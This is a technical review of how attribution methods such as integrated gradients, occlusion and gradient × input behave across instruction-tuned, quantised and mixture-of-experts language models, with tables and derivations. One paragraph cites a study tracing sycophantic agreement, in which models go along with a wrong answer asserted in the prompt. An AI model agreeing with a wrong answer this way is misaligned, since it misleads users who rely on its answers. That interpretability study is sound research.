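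The rankings of the attribution methods give better evidence. For each text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods by the share of tokens they needed under each of the seven replacements, then calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings. In the fine-tuned model, all seven replacements gave similar rankings. In the instruction-tuned model, the three editors gave similar rankings, but these had low correlations with the rankings from the other four replacements. Mask tokens are thus an acceptable shortcut for testing methods on the fine-tuned model but not on the instruction-tuned one. These correlations compare versions of the test, and the study does not measure how closely the attribution methods' scores agree.

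This problem can also occur without instruction tuning. On GPT-2, a base model, Basu and Chakraborty found that the gradient score beat random tokens 52.8 percent of the time when they deleted the remaining words, but 22.0 percent of the time when they replaced them with unknown-word tokens. For attention weights, the figure fell from 59.8 to 12.9 percent.

### Gradient norms lead, but by less after instruction tuning

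The next table shows the percentage of tokens hidden with the Pythia 1.4B editor for 200 texts each from SST2, IMDb and AG News, which contains news items on four topics. FT is the fine-tuned model and IT is the instruction-tuned one.

| Method | FT, SST2 | FT, IMDb | FT, AG News | IT, SST2 | IT, IMDb | IT, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm ($p=1$) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
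| Gradient norm ($p=2$) | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 46.6 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| IG | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random tokens | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On both review datasets, random edits work about equally well on the two models, so the instruction-tuned model is not much harder to influence in general. But the best method's lead over random edits is smaller on the instruction-tuned model, falling from 11 percentage points to 4 on SST2 and from 15 to 4 on IMDb. The lead also shrinks when measured by the share of labels changed. On SST2, edits guided by the gradient norm ($p=1$) changed 67.5 percent of the fine-tuned model's labels, compared with 22.5 percent for random edits. They changed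 34.5 percent of the instruction-tuned model's labels, compared with 21.0 percent for random edits.

The ranking of the methods is only partly the same in the two models. In this table, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.77 on SST2, 0.66 on IMDb and 0.06 on AG News. The ranking in the instruction-tuned model also depends on the measure. On SST2, occlusion needed the fewest edits, but the gradient norm changed more labels. On IMDb, occlusion needed fewer edits than random selection but changed fewer labels with all three editors. These differences are too small to justify choosing one method over another.

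The failure to beat random selection on AG News applies to the instruction-tuned model. With both Pythia editors, every method did slightly worse than random tokens. With GPT-J, Kernel SHAP appears to do better, at 37.2 percent of tokens against 39.2 for random selection, but that figure is inconsistent with its success rate. Only 19 percent of the labels changed, so even if each had changed at the first step, the average would be at least

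$$0.19 \times 10 + 0.81 \times 50 = 42.4$$

All the GPT-J results for this model on AG News have the same problem.

In the fine-tuned model, occlusion beat random tokens on AG News with every editor, but only by 1.0 to 3.3 points. No method changed more than a quarter of the AG News labels in either model. If many words in a news item indicate its topic, rewriting half of them may not change the label, whichever method picks them. The weak results on AG News could therefore come from the test as much as from the methods.

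### Why IG and Kernel SHAP did no better than chance

IG and Kernel SHAP were close to random even in the fine-tuned model, where the other methods did well on reviews. Their settings may explain this. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran IG with five steps, far below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested, and they do not report how many samples they used for Kernel SHAP.

They also combined the scores of these two methods differently. For each method, they needed the difference between the scores for the predicted label, $S^t$, and those for the runner-up, $S^f$. For IG and Kernel SHAP, they first scaled both lists to length 1:

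$$S^C = \frac{S^t}{\lVert S^t\rVert} - \frac{S^f}{\lVert S^f\rVert}$$

Scaling the scores before subtracting them can hide which words matter more. Suppose two words score 6 and 2 for "positive" and 3 and 1 for "negative". Subtracting the raw scores gives 3 and 1, so the first word matters more. After scaling, both lists become 0.95 and 0.32, and the difference is zero for both words. Only IG and Kernel SHAP used this scaling, and only they were near chance on the fine-tuned model's reviews. Rerunning them without it would be an easy way to check whether it caused those results. Until then, the results are weak evidence against either method, especially since IG came a close second on Gemma 2 2B in Edin and colleagues' tests.

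### Training or prompting?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that attribution methods are less effective on models without task-specific fine-tuning. The two Gemma models share an architecture and a size, but one was trained on thousands of labelled examples of the task, while the other had general instruction tuning instead and works from a prompt. The editors were also trained on the same datasets as the fine-tuned model, so they may be better at finding words that affect its predictions. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model on the same tasks and repeating the test would show how much of the gap comes from the task training.

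Basu and Chakraborty suggest that instruction tuning makes sentiment attributions more faithful. On IMDb, attention weights beat random tokens 71 to 95 percent of the time in their four instruction-tuned or chat models, but only 44 to 53 percent in their three base models. However, none of these models are matched pairs. The base Llama is version 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, while the instruction-tuned one is version 3.2 with 3 billion. At least one base model, GPT-2, also could not do the task. In a separate test of prompts, it labelled only 42 percent of the reviews correctly with the standard wording, which is worse than guessing. Its attributions may look unfaithful because it barely uses the text to choose a label.

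### Before and after a training stage

Few later studies compare attributions on the same language model before and after a stage of training, and none of those described here compares gradient methods with perturbation methods.

Tan and colleagues followed one reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They collected instruction-following mistakes from an early checkpoint and applied AttnLRP to the same cases at twelve later checkpoints. The attribution scores shifted most during supervised fine-tuning, particularly between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Preference training moved them further in the same direction, and reinforcement learning changed them only modestly.

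The study's design accounts for part of this shift. Tan and colleagues chose cases that the early checkpoint got wrong, so later checkpoints would probably do better on them even without improving overall. The scores also roughly sum to the logit difference between the wrong token and the right one, so they tend to fall as that difference falls. The study uses only one attribution method, so it cannot show whether training changes the agreement between methods.

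*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern for internal features, whose ranking changed little between checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning and much more during reinforcement learning. Both findings can be true, since a model may reorganise its internal features while relying on the same words in the prompt.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using identically phrased multiple-choice questions in which the prompt asserts a wrong answer. The ten early heads with the largest effects in the instruction-tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. Selecting heads for their strength in one model exaggerates the gap, but early heads as a group also had larger effects after tuning, with a slope of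 1.33 between the two models. An attribution method that ranks heads differently in the two versions may therefore be correct for both.

Comparing matched pairs still requires choosing a prompt format. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) finds differences between the activations of Gemma 2 2B and its instruction-tuned version, but cautions that some may arise because the instruction-tuned model received plain text instead of its usual chat format.

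### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, used IG to count the neurons that contributed strongly to answers on BoolQ. They looked at the first, middle and last layers of five models.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
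| Llama 2 7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

From 16 to 4 bits, the number of important neurons rises in three models and falls in two. The two Qwen models change in opposite directions. Almost all of Mistral's drop is in the first layer, where the count falls from 513 to 142. But the count doesn't indicate whether the same neurons remain important. It also depends on the highest score, because Singh and Sajjad counted neurons that scored above 80 percent of the maximum.

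Small input-token scores are the most vulnerable to changes in numerical precision. Tan and colleagues note that running a model in 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision can change logit differences by up to about 0.5. A change of that size could erase an occlusion score of 0.2 or reverse its sign, but a score of 5 would remain positive.

*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) directly compares a gradient method, Grad-CAM, with a perturbation method, LIME, on five convolutional image networks before and after quantisation. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's scores on the full-precision network and on the quantised one.

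| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | LIME, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.958 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.715 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.748 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.228 | 0.593 | 0.109 |

Both methods are stable on DenseNet161, but on MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, LIME's scores change far more than Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM produces coarse, smooth maps, which tend to correlate well anyway, so the gap does not prove gradients are more robust to quantisation. Apart from a near tie at the top, the networks rank in the same order under both methods at 8 bits, which suggests some architectures are more sensitive than others.

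Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, studied how quantisation affects the explanations that Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models write about their own answers. They found that it lowered faithfulness by at most 3.9 percent on average. Written explanations are not attribution scores, so a team that checks its attribution method on a 16-bit Llama and deploys a 4-bit version needs to repeat the check on the 4-bit version.

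## Integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts model

The language models compared so far are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In most of their layers, a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the single feed-forward block, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, uses 16 of 896 experts, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 75 open-weight MoE models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS, GLM-5, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The Qwen family also includes recent dense models, such as Qwen3.8-27B in the gallery, so a check on a dense Qwen model may not hold for an MoE one.

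### Why the output can jump

The router gives each expert $i$ a score $z_i(x)$ and keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. In the standard form that Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, analyse, the layer's output is

$$y(x) = \sum_{i\in S} G_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad G_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

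where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The weights $G_i$ change smoothly with the input as long as $S$ stays the same. But suppose expert $a$ only just makes the set, and a tiny change in the input lets expert $b$ overtake it. Their scores are equal at that point, so $b$ takes over exactly the weight that $a$ had, and the output jumps by $G_a(E_b - E_a)$. If the weight is 0.1 and the two outputs are 5 and −3 (treating them as single numbers), the jump is −0.8, however small the change in the input.

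Small changes seldom switch the top expert. *L2R* (2026) reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 left a standard router's top expert unchanged 97 percent of the time. Integrated gradients (IG), however, moves the input all the way from the baseline to the real text, so the top expert can switch many times along the path.

### A step that gradients cannot see

IG scores should add up to the change in output from the baseline. This property, called completeness, depends on the function being continuous everywhere, a condition that Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote and that an MoE layer violates.

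Take a function that equals $x$ below 0.5 and $x+2$ from 0.5 upwards, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output rises from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 on both sides of the step, so IG averages a row of ones and gives a score of 1, whether it samples 20 points or 20,000. The missing 2 is the height of the step. In general, for a path $f(t)$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$ with jumps at $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_J$,

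$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\big]$$

and sampled gradients approximate only the integral.

### Fixing the experts in OLMoE

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the shortfall on OLMoE-1B-7B, an MoE model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The model answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen applied IG to the logit of each answer token, with zero embeddings as the baseline, and calculated the residual, which is the part of the change in output that the scores miss:

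$$\frac{\sum_t \big|\sum_i A_i^{(t)} - \big(f_t(\mathbf{x}) - f_t(\mathbf{x}')\big)\big|}{\sum_t \big|f_t(\mathbf{x}) - f_t(\mathbf{x}')\big|}$$

Here $t$ runs over the answer tokens. Zero means complete scores, and the residual can exceed 100 percent if the scores overshoot.

Nguyen calculated the residual in two ways for 60 of the questions. In the first, the router chose experts again at every point on the path. In the second, the model kept the experts chosen for the real input, and only their weights could change. The median residual with the first method was 56 percent at 20 steps, 121 percent at 50 and 47 percent at 200. With the experts fixed, it fell from 37 percent at 50 steps to 17 percent at 200. Fixing the experts gave the lower residual on 57 of the 60 questions at 200 steps. Smaller tests on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B showed the same general pattern.

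Nguyen concludes that expert switching is the main source of the residual. Switching clearly contributes, but if missed jumps were the only cause, the residual would level off as the number of steps grows. Instead, it doubles and then falls by more than half. The sum over 200 points is probably still a poor approximation of the integral. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), IG needed about 500 steps on Llama and Mistral models and more on a Qwen model. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that very large gradients near the zero baseline dominate the sum.

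Switching experts also changes the gradient abruptly, which makes sampling harder, so fixing the experts may have helped for that reason too. A run with several thousand steps would separate the two effects, because it would reduce the sampling error but not the missed jumps. Nguyen also ran the model in 16-bit precision, so rounding may add to the residual.

### The comparison with Steerling-8B

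Nguyen contrasts OLMoE with Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model that fills in a row of mask tokens over several rounds. The order in which it fills them is set while it generates the answer. Nguyen replayed that order along the IG path, so no discrete choice could change. The base version's residual fell from 97 percent with one step to 18 percent with 256. The instruction-tuned version's residual reached 13 percent with 2,048 steps, though it rose slightly at some step counts along the way.

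Nguyen acknowledges that comparing these two models cannot isolate the cause, because they also differ in architecture, size and training data. OLMoE with fixed experts had a similar residual at a similar number of steps. A dense model that generates text from left to right would be a useful control. If its residual also fell steadily, the absence of expert switching would be enough to explain Steerling's result without diffusion.

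Nguyen works for Guide Labs, which makes Steerling-8B, and co-wrote the model's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Guide Labs advertises the model's ability to trace its output back to the prompt in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), so a favourable comparison serves the company's interests. However, Nguyen used public models and data and declined to compare the sizes of the two models' residuals.

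### Swapping experts in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4

A perturbation study provides cleaner evidence about the jumps. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced active experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B with inactive ones, in two or three layers at a time, at the last token of 24 multiple-choice questions. They measured the change in the logit difference between the correct answer and its strongest competitor, then estimated the same change with Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction, at five points. One version of the test allowed later layers to route to other experts, while the other kept their original experts fixed.

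| | Qwen3.6, free | Qwen3.6, fixed | Gemma 4, free | Gemma 4, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the true effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Average error of the estimate | 0.0553 | 0.0002 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |
| Share of the five largest effects found | 63% | 100% | 78% | 98% |

Holding the later experts fixed removed about 99 percent of the error in both models. With free routing, we compared five points with 20 on a subset of the swaps. The error stayed at 0.0569 in Qwen and fell only from 0.115 to 0.113 in Gemma. This is the constant error expected from the step function.

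Xu and colleagues used 32-bit precision. In their earlier 16-bit runs on one dataset, Qwen's error was about twice as high (0.128 against 0.063). This is another reason to suspect that rounding affected the OLMoE results.

Gradient estimates did not save compute here, although they usually do. On Qwen, evaluating all 32 swaps for a question took 220 seconds with the five-point estimate and 2.3 seconds by running the altered model. Xu and colleagues also built an estimator that predicts which experts later layers will choose. It reduced the error by 22 to 63 percent, depending on the model and dataset, but it also took longer than running the model.

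### Does fixed routing describe the real model?

Fixing the experts at $x=1$ in the earlier example makes the function $x+2$ everywhere. The output now rises from 2 to 3, so IG's score of 1 is complete. The score is the same as before, but the total change in output has fallen from 3 to 1 because the function no longer has a step.

The results for Qwen and Gemma show a similar substitution. Effects were on average only 7 to 9 percent smaller under fixed routing than under free routing, but individual effects changed far more. The average gap between an effect under free routing and the same effect under fixed routing was 0.058 in Qwen and 0.123 in Gemma, or 54 and 31 percent of the average effect. These gaps are almost equal to the errors of the gradient estimate under free routing. The estimate therefore seems to describe the model as if it could not switch experts.

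OLMoE's zero baseline may avoid part of the problem. In a model without bias terms, zero embeddings give the same output whichever experts process them, so the difference in output between the input and the baseline is the same for both versions. The fixed version still computes its attributions by applying experts to inputs that the router would have sent to other experts.

Fixing the routing doesn't change gradient × input or the gradient norm, because both use the gradient only at the real input, where fixed and free routing select the same experts. Occlusion normally lets the router select experts again after a word is removed, so it includes the jumps that occur when the experts change. A user who wants to know whether deleting a word would change the answer needs free routing. Fixed routing suits the narrower question of how the experts the model used responded to the prompt.

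Some perturbation studies also hold the routing fixed. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the contribution of a single expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring one expert recovered 51 percent as much as restoring its whole layer. In Mixtral-8x7B, the selected expert recovered less than other active experts, and only the pair the router chose stood out. Lu and colleagues caution that the effects they measured do not describe natural rerouting, and that comparing two models cannot show why the results differ.

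Developers could also remove the jumps from the model itself. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces the router's top-$k$ choice with a continuous function, which requires retraining the router. Tran Huu and colleagues blend in experts whose scores are close to the cut-off, which works on existing models. Comparing IG's residual before and after such smoothing would also test how much the jumps matter, though the smoothed model is again a different model.

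### What question the scores answer

Nguyen wants researchers to state whether they fix the routing before they report scores. This choice is part of what Nguyen calls an attribution contract, which specifies the output to explain, the quantity that measures it, the process that generates it, what stays fixed, and which features can receive a score.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." and a user wants to know why it produced "noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, "Le chien est" gets most of the credit, because these words help predict the next one. If the French words stay in place but only the English prompt can receive a score, "black" gets the credit. Both results can be correct, since they explain different things: the next-word prediction and the prompt's influence.

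When every earlier token could receive a score in OLMoE, the model's own earlier output received 29 percent of the total absolute score, the question 25 percent, the system prompt 10 percent, and the chat template's formatting tokens the remaining 36 percent. Nguyen warns against concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered, which the paper calls the self-attribution fallacy. For example, if a summary contains an invented fact, a passage in the source document may still have caused the error even when the words just before the invented fact have high scores.

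Excluding the model's earlier output also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and the rankings with and without it had a Spearman correlation of 0.63. Explaining a token's logit, its log-probability or its probability gave rankings that correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62. For gradient × input, log-probability and probability would always give the same ranking, because the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. IG adds up gradients from many points with different values of $p$, so its rankings can differ.

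Some of the reordering may be numerical error, given how incomplete the scores were. Ranking the tokens under one contract with different numbers of integration steps would show how much of it is error. Even so, a researcher who explains logits in one model family and probabilities in another could easily mistake the effect of that choice for a difference between families.

### Incomplete scores can still be useful

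Nguyen also ran deletion and insertion tests on the OLMoE scores. IG's ranking beat random orders for 91 percent of the answer tokens in the deletion test and 78 percent in the insertion test. The residual correlated only weakly with IG's lead over random orders (−0.26 and −0.22, respectively), so answer tokens with less complete scores tended to have slightly worse rankings. Rejecting the incomplete scores would have discarded mostly useful rankings.

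Random orders are a weak baseline, however, and Nguyen tested no other attribution method. Nguyen also points out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes completeness and so does not apply to incomplete scores, but this is not evidence that IG succeeds.

Conversely, complete scores can still be inaccurate. *IG-Lens* (2026), a method that divides a token's probability among a model's layers, adds up the actual changes in output between points on the path instead of the gradients. Its total is therefore exact with any number of steps, even across a jump, but each layer's share may still be wrong.

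Nguyen does not report whether fixing the routing improves the deletion and insertion results, so it is unclear whether a lower residual leads to a better ranking. None of these studies compares gradient × input or IG with occlusion token by token on an MoE model. Running IG and occlusion with both free and fixed routing would show how much of their disagreement comes from switching experts.

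## Architecture and training differences that could explain disagreement

Model families differ in how they normalise and multiply vectors, where their attention goes, how they split text and what data they learned from. To test whether one of these differences makes gradient and perturbation methods disagree, a researcher has to change it and keep the rest of the model the same. Researchers have done this for normalisation, multiplication and redundant attention, and measured the effect on attributions. They have also trained matched models that differ in their attention sinks, but have not compared the models' attributions. For logit caps and tokenisers, arithmetic shows what could go wrong but not how often it does. Two further sources of error are curvature, in attribution patching, and expert switching, in mixture-of-experts models.

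### Normalisation

A layer that divides a vector by its length and outputs the first entry computes $f(x) = x_1/\lVert x\rVert$. At $(3, 4)$, the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The scores in this table were derived rather than measured on a real model.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.384 | −0.384 |
| Occlusion with zero | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Gradient × input with the length frozen at 5 | 0.6 | 0 |

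The gradient at this point is $(0.128, -0.096)$, which gives the first row. For occlusion, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output to 0, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it to 1. With the length frozen, the function is $x_1/5$, so $x_2$ has no influence.

The two scores in the first row cancel, and Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains why. Suppose that multiplying the input by any positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$. Differentiating $f(cx) = c^k f(x)$ with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives

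$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(x)$$

A linear function without a constant term is homogeneous of degree $k=1$, so its gradient × input scores add up to the output. A normalised layer has $k=0$ because doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so its scores add up to zero whatever the output is. Treating the input length it divides by as a constant restores $k=1$.

Integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline has a different problem. Its scores depend on the small constant $\varepsilon$ that real layers add under the square root, even though this constant has almost no effect on the output. The exact IG scores are 3.75 and −3.15 with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, and 3.31 and −2.71 with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. Both pairs add up to 0.6, so a completeness check would not detect this dependence.

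In a transformer, gradient × input for a token measures how the prediction would change if the token's embedding became slightly longer. In a Llama-like decoder with only one layer, every token before the last affects the prediction solely through attention, which receives the embedding after normalisation. Normalisation removes the change in length, so gradient × input is zero for each of those tokens (ignoring $\varepsilon$), even if deleting one of them would change the prediction completely.

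Residual connections change this in deeper models. After the first layer, a position holds its embedding plus whatever that layer added, and lengthening only the embedding changes the direction of the sum. Suppose the embedding is $(3, 4)$ and a block adds a fixed vector $(5, 2)$. The layer above then normalises $(8, 6)$ and outputs 0.8. Gradient × input gives the embedding a total of −0.084 and the added vector a total of +0.084. The embedding's total is negative because the block raised the output, which is one way an important token could end up with a negative score.

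When a model adds position embeddings, gradient × input scores can also depend on which vector a program treats as the input. BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each token's embedding and immediately normalises the sum. If the program treats the sum as the input, every token scores zero. If it treats only the token's own embedding as the input, the token's score is exactly the negative of the combined score of the position and segment vectors. This does not happen in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a vector.

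Normalisation does not force the gradient's norm to zero in any of these cases. This is consistent with the finding that the gradient norm outperformed gradient × input on shortcuts planted in BERT, although cancelling signs could also explain that result.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm. If $R$ stands for gradient × input scores, $x$ for the layer's input and $y$ for its output, then

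$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, about 0.001% of the total attribution remains after each LayerNorm. They also proved that attention heads generally fail to preserve the total, because the attention weights depend on the same vectors that they multiply. To fix both problems, they treated the normalisation factor and the attention weights as constants in the backward pass.

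One test replaced every word of a text with an unknown-word token, restored the highest-scored words first and tracked the probability of the right class. The area under this probability curve (higher is better), averaged over seven text datasets, was 0.553 for random scores and 0.709 for gradient × input. Freezing the attention weights raised the gradient × input score to 0.721, freezing the normalisation raised it to 0.763, and freezing both raised it to 0.770. Freezing the normalisation therefore accounts for most of the improvement in these classifiers.

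Attribution with frozen normalisation can still disagree with removal, as the second entry in the example does (0 against −0.4). Baroni and colleagues measured this gap in GPT-2 small. They compared direct logit attribution, which estimates how much an attention head adds directly to a token's logit while the final normalisation stays frozen, with the effect of subtracting the head's output and normalising again. The estimate was off by 49 percent of the average effect in the original model, 58 percent in the fine-tuned control and 0 percent in the model without LayerNorm. This is direct evidence that normalisation makes the two methods disagree. It is consistent with the failure of attribution patching to improve on the same models, because only the final normalisation lies between a head's direct contribution and the logit, whereas a patch to the residual stream also passes through all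 later attention and feed-forward blocks.

### Products that count twice

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and attention weights by values. Gated feed-forward blocks also multiply two vectors. Edin and colleagues give an example in which an input of 3 is multiplied by weights of 4 and 5 to give a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero reduces the product by 180, but the gradient is $4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$, and multiplying it by the input gives 360. This is twice the product because, by Euler's theorem, gradient times input equals $k$ times the output for a homogeneous function of degree $k$, and here $k=2$.

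Gradient × input doubles a word's contribution through products but not through linear paths, so it can change the ranking of words. If a word adds 5 to the output along a linear path and subtracts 3 through a product, removing it lowers the output by 2, but gradient × input gives $5 - 6 = -1$, which has the wrong sign.

IG correctly gives 180 here, because its gradient rises from 0 to 120 along the path and averages 60, and $3 \times 60 = 180$. Edin and colleagues get the same result from a single gradient by halving it at each product. Halving is right only when both factors depend on the same input. If the query comes from one word and the key from another, removing either word eliminates the whole 180, and unmodified gradient × input correctly gives 180 to each. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their correction is too coarse for such cases.

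GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, so double counting should affect them less than it affects Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Edin and colleagues' tests on input tokens included only the three gated families, so this prediction is still unconfirmed.

### Redundant attention

Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 on three positions with values of 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 0.98. If a researcher removes the first position's attention score, the softmax redistributes its weight, mostly to the second position, and the output falls only to 0.96. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Removing both the first and second positions' scores lowers the output to 0.

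The gradient misses the dependence too. Write $a_j$ for the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ for its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ for the gradient of the output $z$ with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The first two positions have the same $g$, so their term is zero and only the third position contributes, giving $0.49 \times 0.02 = 0.0098$. Raising one score gives that position more weight but takes nearly the same amount from a position with the same content.

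Self-repair brings both gradient and single-removal attribution scores close to zero, so they agree with each other but disagree with methods that remove several things at once. It only affects influence that passes through the attention scores, so a word can still get a high attribution score through its value, the content that the head copies.

Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts grow with the number of heads and the prompt length, and they depend on the cut-offs used to define redundancy, so they are a poor way to compare model families. To correct for self-repair, Edin and colleagues flatten the attention weights in the backward pass with a softmax temperature of 2. In the example, this makes the gradient about four times as large. They point out that a joint estimate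 is only appropriate if the change would affect several attention scores together.

### The same corrections in five models

Edin and colleagues' GIM combines a frozen normalisation, halved products and the softmax correction. In one experiment they left out each correction in turn, and in another they added each one separately to an uncorrected score whose results match those of gradient × input. Together, the experiments test every combination of the three corrections. The table gives comprehensiveness, averaged over their six datasets.

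| Model | No correction | Frozen normalisation | Halved products | Both | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Euler's theorem suggests why the first two corrections might work only in combination. When the backward pass includes the normalisation, the total is zero, so there is no doubling for halving to correct. Freezing the normalisation raises $k$ to 2 for a product of queries and keys, and halving then brings the total down to the right size. Qwen 2.5 1.5B fits this explanation, since freezing alone makes its scores worse, halving alone does nothing, and the combination nearly doubles comprehensiveness. Llama 3.2 1B fits less well, because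 freezing alone already helps a good deal.

The effect of the frozen normalisation also differs between models. On BoolQ, leaving it out of GIM cut comprehensiveness from 0.69 to 0.36 on Llama 3.2 1B but raised it from 0.61 to 0.67 on Qwen 2.5 3B. Sufficiency got worse on the Qwen model, rising from 0.23 to 0.39, so the frozen normalisation had some benefit there too.

The softmax correction changes the averages by at most 0.04 and lowers one of them. Every input may contain redundant attention, but correcting for it hardly affects these rankings.

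These experiments changed only the backward pass, so they show what the gradient misses in each model, but not why a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters responds differently from one with 1.5 billion. Normalisation and gating work the same way in both, so the likely causes are size and the learned weights.

### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, called an attention sink, regardless of what it is. The vector at that position often contains massive activations, a few entries thousands of times larger than usual. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every vocabulary item at the first position of seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the items produced massive activations there, so these activations depend far more on the position than on the word.

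The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Sun and colleagues found that this map turns the token's vector towards a direction that one or two early blocks amplify enormously. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the resulting large entries to one layer. These entries stay in the residual stream until a late block cancels them. After normalisation, only the large entries matter, so the first token looks nearly the same in every prompt, and heads can learn to use it as a default target.

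Sinks also concentrate gradients. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output at position $t$, the gradient with respect to the value at $s$ is $\sum_t a_{ts}\,g_t$. A token that receives attention from every later position therefore also receives gradient from every later position. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, compared the first token's gradient with the average over the next 31 tokens in Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B and models they trained. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times as large.

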